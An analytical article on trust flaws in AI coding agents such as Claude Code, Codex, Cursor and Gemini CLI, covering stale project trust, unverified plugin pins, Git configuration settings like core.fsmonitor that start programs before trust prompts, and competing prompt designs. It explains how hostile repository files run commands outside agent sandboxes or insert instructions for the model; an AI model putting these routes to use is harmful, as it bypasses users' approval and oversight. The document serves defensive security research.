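In February 2026 the AI security firm Mindgard reported stale trust in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In each tool, once a user had trusted a project, a later change to the project's configuration took effect the next time the user opened the project, with no new prompt. All three vendors closed the reports without treating the behavior as a vulnerability. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, published in May, describes the findings and the vendors' replies.

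Like Cursor's flaw, the Claude Code example paired a familiar server name with a different command. Mindgard also found nine other ways to exploit the same gap in Claude Code, all through files that Git tracks. Some could run commands, and others could leak data or insert instructions for the model.

In Codex, a changed project file could also affect the sandbox, the approval rules and the choice of model provider. OpenAI may since have partly fixed this, because Codex 0.129.0 started ignoring some dangerous settings in project files. Gemini CLI lists a project's MCP servers only in its first dialog, so users don't see servers that someone adds or changes later.

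The table gives the vendors' reasons as Mindgard reports them.

| Vendor | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Informative | Trusting a folder includes what the repository contains later, and users should rely on pull requests and code review |
| OpenAI | Informational, priority P5 | The user had already trusted the repository, and prompts after each change could cause approval fatigue |
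| Google | Won't fix, intended behavior | Trust applies to the folder |

Approval fatigue is the habit of accepting prompts without reading them because there are too many. The vendors agreed with Mindgard about what their tools did but not about whether it was a security problem.

#### What the user agreed to

Mindgard argues that nobody who accepts a trust prompt knowingly approves every future commit by every future contributor. Approval given in January also covers commits by someone who steals a colleague's token in March or a contractor who joins in July. The user can't limit trust to certain people or to commits before a certain date.

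Anthropic's reading has some basis, because the question in its dialog is about a project, and projects normally keep changing. Developers also continue to trust their employer's repositories as the code changes. But if the answer is meant to cover future changes, the dialog should make that clear, and the wording that Adversa AI quoted in May did not.

#### Code review

Anthropic's reliance on code review is less convincing. Mindgard points out that a reviewer can easily miss a one-word change to a startup command in a forty-file pull request, especially if they don't know that the setting starts a program. Check Point made a similar argument about Claude Code's settings file.

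Review also has to happen before the agent opens the changed files. The worm of June 2026 used stolen credentials to commit directly to repositories, so there was no pull request to review. A developer who switches to a colleague's branch to review it may open an agent there to help, and the agent would run the changed startup command before the developer had finished reading.

The vendors' better argument, which Mindgard barely addresses, is that a colleague who can change a startup command can usually change the project's tests too, and the developer will probably run those the same day. The June worm changed both, and asking the developer to approve the changed hooks again would have exposed only the hooks.

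Still, a check on startup commands is worth having because they run as soon as the project opens, often outside the agent's permission rules and sandbox. Tests run only when someone starts them, and those protections can apply if the agent does so.

#### Approval fatigue

Mindgard replies to OpenAI that startup configuration rarely changes once a project is set up. It estimates that most users would see no new prompts in an ordinary week, and one when somebody else changed the configuration. That seems plausible, but Mindgard gives no measurements, and a team still experimenting with agents may change its configuration often.

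OpenAI also worried that several tools might each ask about the same change. Cursor has run hooks from a Claude Code settings file, so a developer who uses both could get two prompts for one edit. Mindgard accepts that the vendors would need to coordinate, but doesn't think this justifies leaving out the check.

Mindgard cites Cursor's fix and Microsoft's VS Code documentation as evidence that the check is practical. According to the documentation, users who add an MCP server or change its configuration must confirm that they trust it before VS Code starts it. Mindgard calls these "the exact fix", a slight exaggeration because both concern MCP servers, while its proposal also covers hooks and other files.

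Its comparison with GitHub Actions, which runs a project's automated jobs, is weaker. To guard against outsiders, GitHub may require a maintainer's approval before it runs jobs for a pull request from a fork, a separate copy of the repository. Mindgard's attacker has a colleague's access to the repository itself, so that rule wouldn't apply.

### Approving the content as well as the folder

Mindgard's proposed fix ties the user's approval to the content of the configuration. In the example of the documentation server, it would work as follows:

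1. When the developer approves the server in January, the agent computes a hash of its definition, including the command and its arguments. The agent stores the hash with the trust decision, outside the project, where a commit can't change it.
2. Each time the developer opens the project, the agent computes the hash again and compares it with the stored one. In February the two match, so the server starts without a prompt.
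3. In March the hashes differ. The agent holds the server back and shows the developer the old command, the new command and who committed the change.
4. If the developer approves, the agent stores the new hash and starts the server. If they refuse, the server stays off.

The rule in the second step is:

start the server only if hash(current definition) = hash(approved definition)

Mindgard suggests SHA-256, a standard hash function whose output changes if even one character of the input does. An agent can hash the raw text, in which case an added space triggers a prompt, as in Cursor. It can instead parse the definition first and hash only the parts that affect what runs. This avoids prompts about formatting, but the developers have to identify every such part.

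The third step needs more than a hash, because the agent can't reconstruct the old command from one. Mindgard would get the committer's name from Git's history, but that name is easy to fake, and reading it requires running Git at startup. An agent could compare the commands without Git by saving a copy of the approved definition with the hash.

Mindgard's version compares hashes when a session starts, but Claude Code applies most settings changes during a session, so it would have to repeat the comparison every time it reloaded its settings.

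Requiring new approval when a file changes is an older idea than coding agents. The tool direnv runs a script in a folder to set environment variables when a user enters that folder in the terminal, but only after the user has approved the script with the "allow" command. If anyone edits the script, direnv blocks it until the user runs the command again. Developers have worked under this rule for years, which suggests that asking for approval after each change is workable, at least for a single file that changes rarely.

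### Codex's review of hooks

Codex now does something similar for hooks, despite OpenAI's objection to prompts about changes. According to Datadog Security Labs, version 0.122.0 stopped loading hooks from untrusted projects, version 0.129.0 began hashing each hook's exact definition and skipping the hook until the user had reviewed it, and version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup.

OpenAI's *Hooks* explains that a user can list all hooks, see where each one came from, and trust or disable them individually. The same review applies to the user's own hooks and to hooks in plugins. Installing or enabling a plugin doesn't count as trusting its hooks.

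When a hook changes, Codex leaves it off and can continue the session without it. If the user ignores the warning, the new command doesn't run, whereas a dialog that blocks all work might push the user into accepting the command.

This can leave users exposed when the hook is a security measure. OpenAI suggests using hooks to stop staff from pasting access keys into prompts. If a colleague improves such a hook in the shared project, Codex skips it on each teammate's machine until that teammate reviews the change, and nothing scans their prompts until then.

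A company can avoid this with managed hooks, which an administrator sets. Codex trusts these without a review, and users can't turn them off from the hook list. The company has to deliver and update the scripts itself, but it can keep them in a directory outside any project, where a malicious commit can't change them.

Operators of automated jobs can also skip the review with an option whose name begins with "dangerously". OpenAI intends it for jobs whose hooks someone has already checked another way. Using it routinely would bring back stale trust, because Codex would run hooks without checking whether they had changed.

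Datadog's tests of version 0.143.0 showed that Codex does not extend the review to MCP servers. The change in the January example would still have worked in that version because it affected a server, not a hook. Mindgard found that Codex already computed a fingerprint of the whole project configuration, and argued that OpenAI only had to use it to cancel an old approval. Extending the review to MCP servers should therefore be fairly easy, although OpenAI may think the extra prompts are not worth it.

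A more recent change made the saved trust decision more explicit without tying it to the project's files. According to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Codex 0.169.0, released in November, keeps project configuration and MCP servers off during headless runs in untrusted directories, even when the operator lets the agent write to the project. Operators can enable them with an option that saves trust for the project. If Codex still treats MCP servers as it did in Datadog's tests, that saved trust also covers any server command changed later.

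### When the definition points to another file

A hook's definition is often just an instruction to run a script elsewhere in the project, as in several of OpenAI's own examples. The March attacker could therefore edit the script and leave the definition unchanged. The hash of the definition would still match, so Codex would run the new code without a review.

To address this, Mindgard proposes also hashing the files that the configuration refers to, and any files those refer to in turn. This is easy when the configuration names one script but harder when that script loads other files, because the agent would have to work out which ones, and a script can choose them while it runs. Hashing the project's files also doesn't cover code that a script downloads or a package whose version isn't fixed.

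Red Hat (2026) describes the same chain in plugins for Claude Code. A skill can call a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server, although the user agreed only to install the plugin.

Covering more files also strengthens OpenAI's argument about fatigue. The number of prompts one person sees in a year is at most:

prompts = changes to the covered files × tools that check them

Suppose the startup definitions change four times a year and the scripts they use change once a week. A developer with one agent would see about four prompts a year if the agent hashed only the definitions, and up to 56 if it also hashed the scripts. Mindgard recommends hashing both, but its estimate of almost no prompts better fits hashing only the definitions.

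One compromise is to hash the scripts that run at startup and keep them few and short, so that they rarely need editing. A team could also move them out of the project, as companies can with managed hooks. Neither arrangement covers code that a script downloads, so a reviewer has good reason to reject a startup script that downloads code.

### Pinned plugins that agents did not check

A stored hash protects users only if the agent compares it with the code it is about to run. On 17 September 2026, the security firm AIR published a flaw involving this comparison. Coding agents install plugins from online marketplaces, and a marketplace can pin a plugin to one reviewed version to prevent later tampering. The pin is a commit hash, which Git uses to identify an exact snapshot of a repository.

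AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version of a plugin but never verified that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the agent install different code, and the installation would still appear to match the pin. The attack required no clicks, but the user had to have a plugin from a repository the attacker controlled.

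That condition is plausible. AIR says its earlier research involved the takeover of repositories behind 925 skills already in use, affecting 134,000 agents. These are the company's own figures, and it sells a plugin marketplace that it says the flaw did not affect. AIR is still right that even when a marketplace records the correct hash, only the agent can check what has arrived on the user's machine.

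The fix is a small check that the agent runs after downloading a plugin. If the downloaded version differs from the pinned one, the agent stops. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) lists Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0 as the fixed versions. As of 21 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan one for Gemini CLI because it was retiring the tool.

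## Git at startup again: coding agents, November 2025 to autumn 2026

In 2021, Microsoft and JetBrains stopped their editors from running Git in untrusted folders, because a repository's local Git configuration can name a program for Git to run. Several coding agents later shipped with the same flaw. They ran Git to find the current branch and changed files, and some did so before the user had answered the trust prompt.

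In an early case, Claude Code read the user's email address from Git's settings at startup and inserted it into a command, according to Vulners' *CVE-2025-59041*. A malicious value in that setting could therefore run code before the user accepted the trust dialog. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.105.

### SonarSource's two rounds

SonarSource recorded what Claude Code did before its trust dialog and found the same status query that had made VS Code vulnerable. Anthropic stopped Claude Code from running that query before the dialog in version 2.0.34, which The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) dates to 5 November 2025.

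Nizry then examined version 2.0.50 and found five other Git commands that still ran before the dialog. The commands looked up the repository's remote address, the user's email address, the list of worktrees, whether the folder was inside a repository, and which files recent commits had changed.

All five only read information, so a developer reviewing the startup code could easily have judged them safe. Even Nizry, who was looking for a way to exploit them, needed several attempts. Some promising settings failed only because of how Claude Code happened to call Git and collect its output. Nizry eventually found that a project could make the history query check commit signatures using a program the project chose, and that this program ran before the user had answered.

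Anthropic had fixed this by 16 December 2025, in version 2.0.71, and Nizry describes the change as gating. The first fix had also used gating, but for only one Git command instead of all of Git.

The email query was still on Nizry's list, although Anthropic had fixed a flaw involving it a few months earlier. Anthropic had probably changed how Claude Code used the result without changing when the query ran. That was enough to fix the reported flaw, but Claude Code still started Git in an untrusted folder.

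### The flaw returns in version 2.1.193

SonarSource published its findings on 30 April 2026. On 26 June, Francisco Rosales of the security firm Manifold Security reported that Claude Code was again running a project's core.fsmonitor command at startup, before the user accepted the trust dialog. Rosales had confirmed this in version 2.1.193, released the day before. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate because somebody else had reported the flaw on the same day. It fixed the flaw by version 2.1.196. According to grith, the patch came three days after the report.

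It isn't clear when the flaw came back, because Manifold confirmed only one vulnerable version, 2.1.193, from the more than six months between the December fix and Rosales's report. A user who installed the fixed version in December and kept updating would have ended up with a vulnerable one.

Anthropic's changelog offers no explanation. In *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, paddo (2026) read the entries for 2.0.34, 2.1.196 and every later version up to early September, and found no mention of Git or the trust dialog. When paddo tested version 2.1.259 with a harmless script in a repository nobody had trusted, running Git by hand started the script, but a headless run of Claude Code did not. The startup flaw therefore appears to be fixed, at least in headless runs.

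In July Rosales reported a similar flaw in Claude Code's cloud review feature. Anthropic already had an internal ticket for the problem and closed the report as a duplicate. Manifold found the flaw still unfixed in version 2.1.252 on 1 September and has withheld the details.

### A Cursor flaw that arrived with an ordinary clone

Manifold published a related finding about Cursor's terminal agent on 10 August. The agent can work in a separate Git worktree so that its edits don't disturb the files the developer is using. A new worktree contains no compiled files, so the agent runs a setup step.

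Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* explains that this step read a file in the repository and passed its contents to a shell. The agent ran the commands before asking whether the user trusted the project, and it did not check them or ask the user about them first.

An attack using this flaw was easier to deliver than one using the local Git configuration. The commands were in Cursor's own setup file, an ordinary project file that came with a normal clone, so the attacker didn't have to persuade anyone to unpack an archive. But the flaw affected only people who started the agent with the worktree option.

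Three days after Manifold's report of 20 July, Cursor's developers made the setup step wait for the trust prompt. Six days later they closed the report as "informative", a label for reports with no security impact. According to Manifold, their reasons were that the user has to clone or open an attacker's repository and that the report did not demonstrate a way around workspace trust.

Neither reason is convincing. Most startup flaws require the user to open a stranger's repository, and Manifold pointed out that this was also true of CVE-2025-64109, an earlier Cursor flaw rated 8.8 in severity. There, another file in the same project directory could start an attacker's server when the user opened the project. The second reason is hard to reconcile with a fix that moved the commands behind the trust prompt.

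Five months after fixing the 2025 flaw, Cursor's developers released the worktree feature, which gave project files another way to start a program.

Users of the worktree option need build 2026.07.23-e383d2b or later, or they can tell the agent to skip the setup step. Cursor's maker published no advisory, and its July changelog doesn't list the build. The update didn't stop the setup step from running outside the sandbox when the user has turned the sandbox on, and Manifold said in August that current builds still did this.

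### GitSpawn

On 1 September Manifold published GitSpawn, a set of eight flaws in seven coding agents. In each case the agent ran Git in a folder whose local Git configuration named a program, and Git started it. The program ran with the user's privileges, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt.

The harness, not the model, started Git, and Git then started the project's program, so the sandbox and permission rules did not apply. According to The Hacker News, Manifold said the flaw was in "the ordinary plumbing underneath" the model.

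The agents were Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Alibaba's Qwen Code, xAI's Grok Build, Nous Research's Hermes Agent and the open-source agent goose. Four of the eight flaws were unpatched at publication.

| Agent | When the project's code ran | Vendor's response | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, at startup | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Closed as a duplicate of a same-day report, then patched | 2.1.196 |
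| Claude Code, review feature | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Closed as a duplicate of an internal ticket | None confirmed |
| Codex | When the user opened or used the repository, without an approval prompt | Published three CVE records | Terminal version 0.131.0, desktop versions below |
| Cursor | Not given | Closed as a duplicate, then patched | Not given |
| goose | When the user started a review, before any trust prompt or contact with the model | Acknowledged and patched | 1.44.0 |
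| Grok Build | At the user's first keystroke | Closed as a duplicate of a report already closed as informative | None confirmed |
| Hermes Agent | Before the user accepted the trust prompt, though accounts differ | No response to six contacts, patched after publication | Probably 0.21.1 |
| Qwen Code | Before the user logged in | Accepted the report | None confirmed |

The goose flaw took effect later in a session than most of the others, because the user first had to ask for a code review. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-72718* (2026), goose then ran Git to collect the changes but did not override the repository's dangerous settings. A user could reasonably expect a review to read the code without running it.

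Accounts differ on when Hermes Agent ran the code. VulnCheck's *Hermes Agent 0.18.2* says it ran after the user opened the repository and sent any message, while HOL's *CVE-2026-71963* says it ran before the first prompt. Hermes Agent called Git automatically from several places, so both may be correct for different calls.

#### What the vendors' replies mean

By paddo's count, vendors closed five of Manifold's reports as duplicates. Several people had therefore found the same flaws independently within a few weeks, and an attacker could have too.

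grith criticizes the duplicate label on the grounds that it describes a report that a vendor read, matched to a known problem and then did not fix. This fits Grok Build and Claude Code's review feature, but Anthropic closed the startup report as a duplicate too and patched the flaw within days. The label shows only that a vendor already knew.

xAI's handling is harder to defend. It had received a report of the Grok Build flaw on 1 July and classed it as informative, and it closed Manifold's later report as a duplicate of that one. A flaw that lets a stranger's folder run any program at the first keystroke clearly has a security impact.

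Hermes Agent's developers had not responded to six attempts to contact them through five channels, but a fix appeared the day after Manifold published. The timing suggests that publication prompted the fix.

### Three CVE records for Codex

OpenAI published its own records for Codex on the same day as GitSpawn and credited three unrelated research groups. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) shows that one report came from Pwn2Own, a contest where researchers attack widely used products.

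All three flaws arose because Codex ran Git automatically and Git applied the repository's local configuration. They differed in which settings the project could use.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) covers both the terminal and desktop versions of Codex. Codex gathered information about a repository without disabling core.fsmonitor, so the project's Git configuration could determine which helper program Git ran. OpenAI fixed the terminal version in 0.131.0.

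The other two flaws affected only the desktop app. In OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026), the local configuration could direct Git to a directory containing the attacker's hooks. In OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026), it could make Git run a filter, a program that converts files as Git processes them. The filter could run as soon as the user opened the folder, without a trust prompt or any contact with the model.

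The desktop fixes for all three are in version 26.519.22136 for macOS and 26.519.21041 for Windows, or 26.519.2081.0 for the Microsoft Store package.

Codex already didn't load a project's Codex settings until the user trusted the project. That rule didn't help here because the dangerous values were in Git's configuration, which Git read by itself. Claude Code's 2025 Yarn flaw worked the same way, with Yarn reading its own settings from the folder.

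OpenCVE lists a severity of 9.8 for the filter flaw and 7.3 for the other two. As with Codex's 2025 flaw, the higher score is based on the mistaken assumption that the attack needs no action from the victim, so the difference is a poor guide to the real danger. According to OpenCVE, none of the three is in the US government's catalog of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited.

People who kept the terminal version up to date were safe well before these records appeared. Datadog had tested version 0.143.0 for its 3 August report, so the fixed version had already been out for at least a month. Paddo found none of the three flaws among the security advisories in Codex's own repository, so anyone still on an older version was less likely to learn about them.

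### Who was exposed

Like the 2021 attack on VS Code, GitSpawn works only if the victim receives a repository with its .git directory intact, so an ordinary clone is not enough. The repository can arrive in an archive, on a shared drive, through a synchronized folder or on a USB stick. According to paddo, all of Manifold's demonstrations used a zip file.

Archives that contain only source code can't carry the attack either. But a consultant who receives a whole project folder from a client is exposed, and has good reason to open it in an agent because the code is unfamiliar.

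HOL advises making a fresh clone from a trusted source instead of opening the copied folder. If such a source exists, this discards the hostile configuration. It would not have helped with Cursor's worktree flaw, because the fresh clone would have included the dangerous file.

HOL advises anyone who opened a copied folder in a vulnerable version of Hermes Agent to also replace the access keys that the agent could reach. HOL found no public evidence that attackers had exploited the flaw.

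### What remains open in December 2026

The four flaws that were unpatched at publication have had different outcomes. Hermes Agent's developers merged a fix on 2 September. According to Nous Research's *Hermes Agent v0.21.1 (v2026.9.7)* (2026), a release five days later included everything on the project's main branch, so it almost certainly contains the fix, although the notes don't mention it.

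Qwen Code 0.22.3 and Grok Build 1.0.13 were vulnerable when Manifold retested them on 1 September, which is the latest firm evidence for either tool. Alibaba and xAI may have released fixes since. Until fixes are confirmed, it is safer not to use either tool in any folder that arrived with its .git directory.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic has fixed the flaw in Claude Code's review feature. grith examined three versions from 2.1.263 to 2.1.266 and found signs that Anthropic had hardened Claude Code's Git calls. It concluded that the change came after 2.1.252, because the review flaw was still open in that version. But Anthropic may have added the hardening in June, when it fixed the startup flaw, and the review feature may not have used it. grith's inspection therefore doesn't establish when the change was made or that the review flaw is fixed.

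### Gating and sanitizing after the regression

Claude Code's 2025 fixes made Git queries safe by gating them, so that Claude Code waited for the user's trust decision before running Git. Outside observers think the 2026 fix sanitizes the queries instead, but Anthropic has not described it publicly.

paddo bases this on Manifold's wording, which refers to a setting that the review feature does not strip. grith searched Claude Code's program files and found text that overrides core.fsmonitor, turns off Git's hooks and restricts the use of bare repositories.

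Both are inferences about how the product works. Text in a program file doesn't show which Git calls use it, or whether some calls also wait for trust. Claude Code postpones at least one Git check until the user trusts the folder, according to Anthropic's documentation, so it may well use both methods. paddo's test fits sanitizing better, since a headless run has no trust dialog to wait for, but Claude Code may instead have skipped the query in that mode.

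paddo argues that sanitizing is the weaker method because developers have to apply it again for every new feature that runs Git. The review feature arrived in version 2.1.111, after the fixes that SonarSource had prompted, and did not get the protection. This is a fair criticism of the result, but it applies to gating too. Manifold reports that the review flaw runs code before the trust prompt, so the feature had also failed to wait. A developer who forgets one safeguard for a new Git call can forget the other.

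The startup flaw supports the same conclusion. Six months after SonarSource confirmed that Claude Code waited for the trust decision, Claude Code was again running a dangerous query before that decision. The delay protects users only as long as every later version preserves it.

An extension that waits for trust in one program can run without it in another. Eclipse Foundation's *Arbitrary code execution via untrusted git repository configuration* describes this problem in Theia, a framework for building code editors that can use VS Code's Git extension. Theia versions up to 1.69.0 started the extension without requiring trust, so the extension ran Git as soon as it detected a repository.

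The new flaws support the main argument for gating, which is that nobody can list every dangerous Git setting. OpenAI needed three records because its automatic Git calls applied three different groups of settings, and Nizry found another route through commands that looked harmless.

The repair to Hermes Agent shows how much work sanitizing takes. Its developers had to protect automatic Git calls in seven parts of the program, including those that summarize the workspace, show changes and set up worktrees. They overrode core.fsmonitor, hooks and the settings for helper programs that supply passwords, display output or open an editor. Commands that show changes needed two more options, and the developers' tests showed that neither was enough on its own.

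grith describes overriding core.fsmonitor and restricting bare repositories as the correct pair of defenses. The Hermes Agent repair suggests that two overrides are far too few for a tool that makes many kinds of Git call.

Sanitizing is still useful where gating can't help. A headless run has no user to prompt, and a user who has trusted a folder may not expect a background query to start a program.

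Either method needs a test that fails if it is removed. Hermes Agent's developers wrote tests that run the real Git against ten routes, and all ten were blocked after the change. Such tests cover only the routes their developers know about. SonarSource's method, which records every program that starts before the user answers the trust prompt, can also expose unknown routes, because under strict gating no Git process should start that early, whatever settings it reads. Running the same check on each new release would have caught Claude Code's early status query before version 2.1.193 reached users.

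## Comparing designs for the first opening of a project

Waiting to run Git until the user answers the trust prompt blocks one way for code to run too early. Designers also have to decide what to ask, how long the answer lasts and how much harm a mistaken answer can do. The flaws and attacks since 2021 suggest seven criteria for judging a design.

| Criterion | What the design should achieve | A case that fell short |
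|---|---|---|
| Order | Nothing the project controls runs before the answer | VS Code's Git extension in 2021 |
| Independence | The project cannot suppress, answer or redirect the question | Claude Code's worktree flaw |
| Disclosure | The user learns what will start | Claude Code's prompt since version 2.1 |
| Changes | The tool notices when the startup code changes | Cursor's approval of servers by name |
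| Few prompts | Questions stay rare enough for people to read them | VS Code's separate prompts before 2021 |
| Headless runs | A safe rule applies when nobody can answer | Gemini CLI's automatic trust |
| Damage | A wrong yes costs little | The fake job interviews |

Some of these pull against each other. A tool that notices every change, for example, has to ask more often.

### A single folder prompt

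Asking once per folder and remembering the answer can satisfy order and independence with few prompts. But the user doesn't learn what will start, and the answer still applies after the files change.

SSH, a program for logging in to other computers securely, has used a similar design for decades. Each server has a key that identifies it. On the first connection, SSH shows the user the key's fingerprint and asks whether to continue. If the user agrees, SSH stores the key and normally refuses any later connection where the key has changed. Security engineers call this trust on first use. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) acknowledges that an attacker can exploit a first connection if the key isn't checked, but allows such connections because no system for looking up servers' keys was widely used.

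SSH remembers the key of each server the user accepts, so it can warn the user if an impostor later takes that server's place. Most coding agents remember only a folder's location on disk, so they also trust whatever is there later. They could not warn the user about every change, because projects change daily and server keys rarely do. The part of a project most like a server key is its startup configuration, which changes less often than the rest.

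An SSH user can also ask the server's administrator for the correct fingerprint, but a job applicant checking a take-home exercise can ask only the recruiter, who may be the attacker.

Prompts become less effective with repetition. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they viewed security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better.

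However, people don't ignore every warning. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only about a third of Firefox's, and about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings. SecurityWeek's comparison of Claude Code's dialog to browser warnings that almost everyone dismisses therefore overstates how often people dismiss browser warnings. Neither study tested trust prompts, so neither shows how often developers accept one unread. But both suggest that a trust prompt should appear rarely and look different when the risk is different, whereas a generic folder prompt looks the same for a developer's old notes and a stranger's exercise.

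### Restricted mode as the starting state

A tool can instead open every new folder in restricted mode and let the user start reading, as Microsoft has done in VS Code since June 2026. The code editor Zed, which previously had no trust decision for projects, adopted this design in December 2025.

Aaron Portnoy of Mindgard reported two flaws in Zed. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68433* (2025), a project's settings could define MCP servers that Zed started as soon as the user opened the project. Tenable's *CVE-2025-68432* covers language servers, the programs that analyze code for an editor. A project could supply its own command for a language server, and Zed ran that command when the user opened a file in the server's language.

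Zed's developers added a trust decision for the whole project in version 0.218.2-pre, rather than blocking those two settings. *Zed Moves Toward Secure-by-Default* (Swanson, 2025) argues that a product's maker should carry the initial burden of security, because developers who have to search through hardening guides will often give up.

In restricted mode, Zed doesn't read the project's settings file, so its developers don't need to label the dangerous settings, as VS Code's developers do. Zed also ignores the project's tasks and debugging configurations, including those written for VS Code, and starts none of its language or MCP servers.

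Zed saves a refusal as well as an acceptance, so a user who only wants to read doesn't have to accept to make the dialog go away. It saves answers separately for each remote connection, so trusting a path on a laptop doesn't trust the same path on a server. If the user clears all saved answers, Zed restarts, because programs started under the old answers might otherwise keep running.

Zed's design has two weak points. First, language servers and MCP servers that the user installed globally still start in an untrusted project. They don't come from the project, but they may read configuration from its folder, as Yarn did in Claude Code's 2025 flaw. Whether project code can run before the trust decision therefore depends partly on those programs. Second, trusting one folder also lets Zed start language servers for single files opened from elsewhere on the same machine, which few users would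 expect.

A user who declines the trust prompt in IBM's Bob can still use the agent in a safe mode. According to IBM, Bob in this mode doesn't load the project's settings, skills or subagents (helper agents) or connect to the project's MCP servers. It asks before every tool call, even if the user has turned on automatic approval.

Bob also leaves out the project's context files, which keeps a stranger's standing instructions away from the model at startup. Malicious text in any file the model reads can still reach it. IBM recommends starting in safe mode to understand an unfamiliar project before trusting it. For the job applicant, this is more useful than VS Code's restricted mode, which disables agents altogether, but it relies more on the user to judge each tool call.

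Bob offers less protection in headless runs, when nobody is at the terminal. Bob Shell, the terminal version, shows no dialog in these runs and looks for a saved trust decision instead. IBM says that if Bob Shell finds none, it treats the folder as trusted. IBM tells operators to record their decisions in advance, but if an operator forgets, even a stranger's project gets full trust.

IBM's rule for folders already marked untrusted is much better. In those folders, Bob Shell overrides any option that approves actions automatically and limits the agent to tools that need no approval, such as those for reading files. Applying the same rule to folders with no saved trust decision would let a job summarize a stranger's pull request without loading the configuration that comes with it.

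Bob Shell and Gemini CLI both first look up a folder's trust status in a connected code editor, and that status overrides the one they saved themselves. This spares the user a prompt, but if the editor treats every folder as trusted, the agent may inherit a permission that the user never gave.

### Saying what will start

Claude Code already follows a good disclosure rule for single actions. According to Anthropic, a permission prompt includes an option to skip future prompts only when it can show everything the saved rule would allow. Claude Code's folder prompt would not meet this rule, because one answer permits servers and hooks that the prompt doesn't list.

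A folder prompt that met the rule would show each command that will start, with its arguments. If the list didn't fit on the screen or the tool couldn't read a configuration file, the prompt would offer only restricted mode. Gemini CLI's list does part of this, and its dialog also prominently displays any errors from the scan. Without those errors, an unreadable file would look empty.

To build such a list, the tool has to read the project's files before the user answers. This is safe only if it treats their contents, and even their names, as text to display. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes an early version of an agent sandbox that copied file names into its rules without escaping them, so a carefully chosen name could become a rule and widen the sandbox.

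Users can also check a project's MCP servers without trusting the project. Anthropic documents a Claude Code command that lists MCP servers and marks a project's unapproved ones as pending, without connecting to them. Users have to know to run the command, so it doesn't replace a list in the trust prompt.

Separate approval for MCP servers and hooks lets the user allow the agent to work in a folder without letting the project's programs start, which a folder prompt can't do. Codex asks for this approval only for hooks, and Claude Code only for servers. A single prompt covering every program that will start would be safer than one per feature, and it would avoid the many prompts that VS Code showed before 2021. It could default to no without blocking the agent's work.

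### Barring dangerous settings from projects

A tool doesn't have to ask about a setting that it never accepts from a project. This also makes the question more independent of the project, because the project can't use the setting to change what the user is asked. However, this design inconveniences teams that share such settings for good reasons.

Kapner and colleagues give some idea of how many projects a ban would affect. Of the 2,660 agent setups they scanned in September 2026, 409 (15.4%) contained at least one of three risky declarations:

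| Declaration | Setups | Share of all setups |
|---|---|---|
| An MCP package with no fixed version | 260 | 9.8% |
| A skill that approves a broad set of tools in advance | 101 | 3.8% |
| A settings rule that approves almost any command | 67 | 2.5% |

Some setups had more than one, so the rows add up to more than 409. The figures count declarations, not attacks or accidents. The researchers did not measure whether an agent loaded the file, whether the user had trusted the project, or whether anyone could exploit it. One researcher reviewed the findings by hand and agreed with the automated labels in 93.3% of cases, but in only 70.7% of those that needed a language model's judgment.

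Barring the broad command rules would affect only about one setup in forty, even in a sample that favors projects with agent tooling, and developers who want such a rule can put it in their own settings. Refusing every MCP package without a fixed version would disrupt about a quarter of the setups that configure MCP. For those, it makes more sense to show the user which version will run, as Kapner and colleagues recommend.

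A list of forbidden settings can rest on a wrong assumption about what a setting permits. The study's scanner, for example, counted rules that allow the file-search program find as approval for arbitrary commands, because find can start other programs. Claude Code does not let such a rule approve those uses. A second program, written to check the scanner, made the same assumption and repeated the mistake. Correcting the mistake removed 62 findings.

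Banning dangerous settings requires knowing what each version of a tool does with each setting, and whoever maintains the ban will sometimes get that wrong. Allowing only settings known to be harmless, as Vim now does for modelines, is safer but breaks some legitimate configurations.

### Asking again after a change

Content-bound approval, which lapses when the approved startup code changes, is the only one of these designs that directly addresses stale trust, but it leads to more prompts. The following example uses invented but plausible numbers to estimate how many.

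Suppose a developer opens 50 projects for the first time this year and keeps using all of them with one agent. Twenty of them define hooks or MCP servers, which matches the 40% of Kapner and colleagues' setups that had MCP configuration but is probably high for ordinary projects. In each of these 20, the startup definitions change four times a year, and the scripts they point to change every week. The developer opens every project often enough to encounter each change separately, and the first prompt for a folder also covers its startup definitions.

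first-year prompts = first openings + (projects with startup code × changes per year)

| Approval covers | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| The folder only | 50 | 0 |
| The folder and its startup definitions | 50 + 20 × 4 = 130 | 80 |
| The folder, the definitions and their scripts | 50 + 20 × 4 + 20 × 52 = 1,170 | 1,120 |

Checking the definitions leads to two or three prompts a week in the first year, which seems bearable. Checking scripts that change weekly would mean more than four prompts every working day, and users would soon stop reading them.

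These figures are high because they assume the developer keeps returning to every project. If the developer worked regularly on only five of the 20 projects and opened the other 15 once, the second row would fall to 70 prompts in the first year and 20 in each later year. The third row would fall to 330 and 280, and scripts would still cause most of the prompts.

The totals also count every prompt equally. A folder prompt usually repeats the same words, while a prompt about a change can show the old and new commands. If Anderson and colleagues' result applies here, the varying prompts should hold attention longer, but this needs to be tested with developers.

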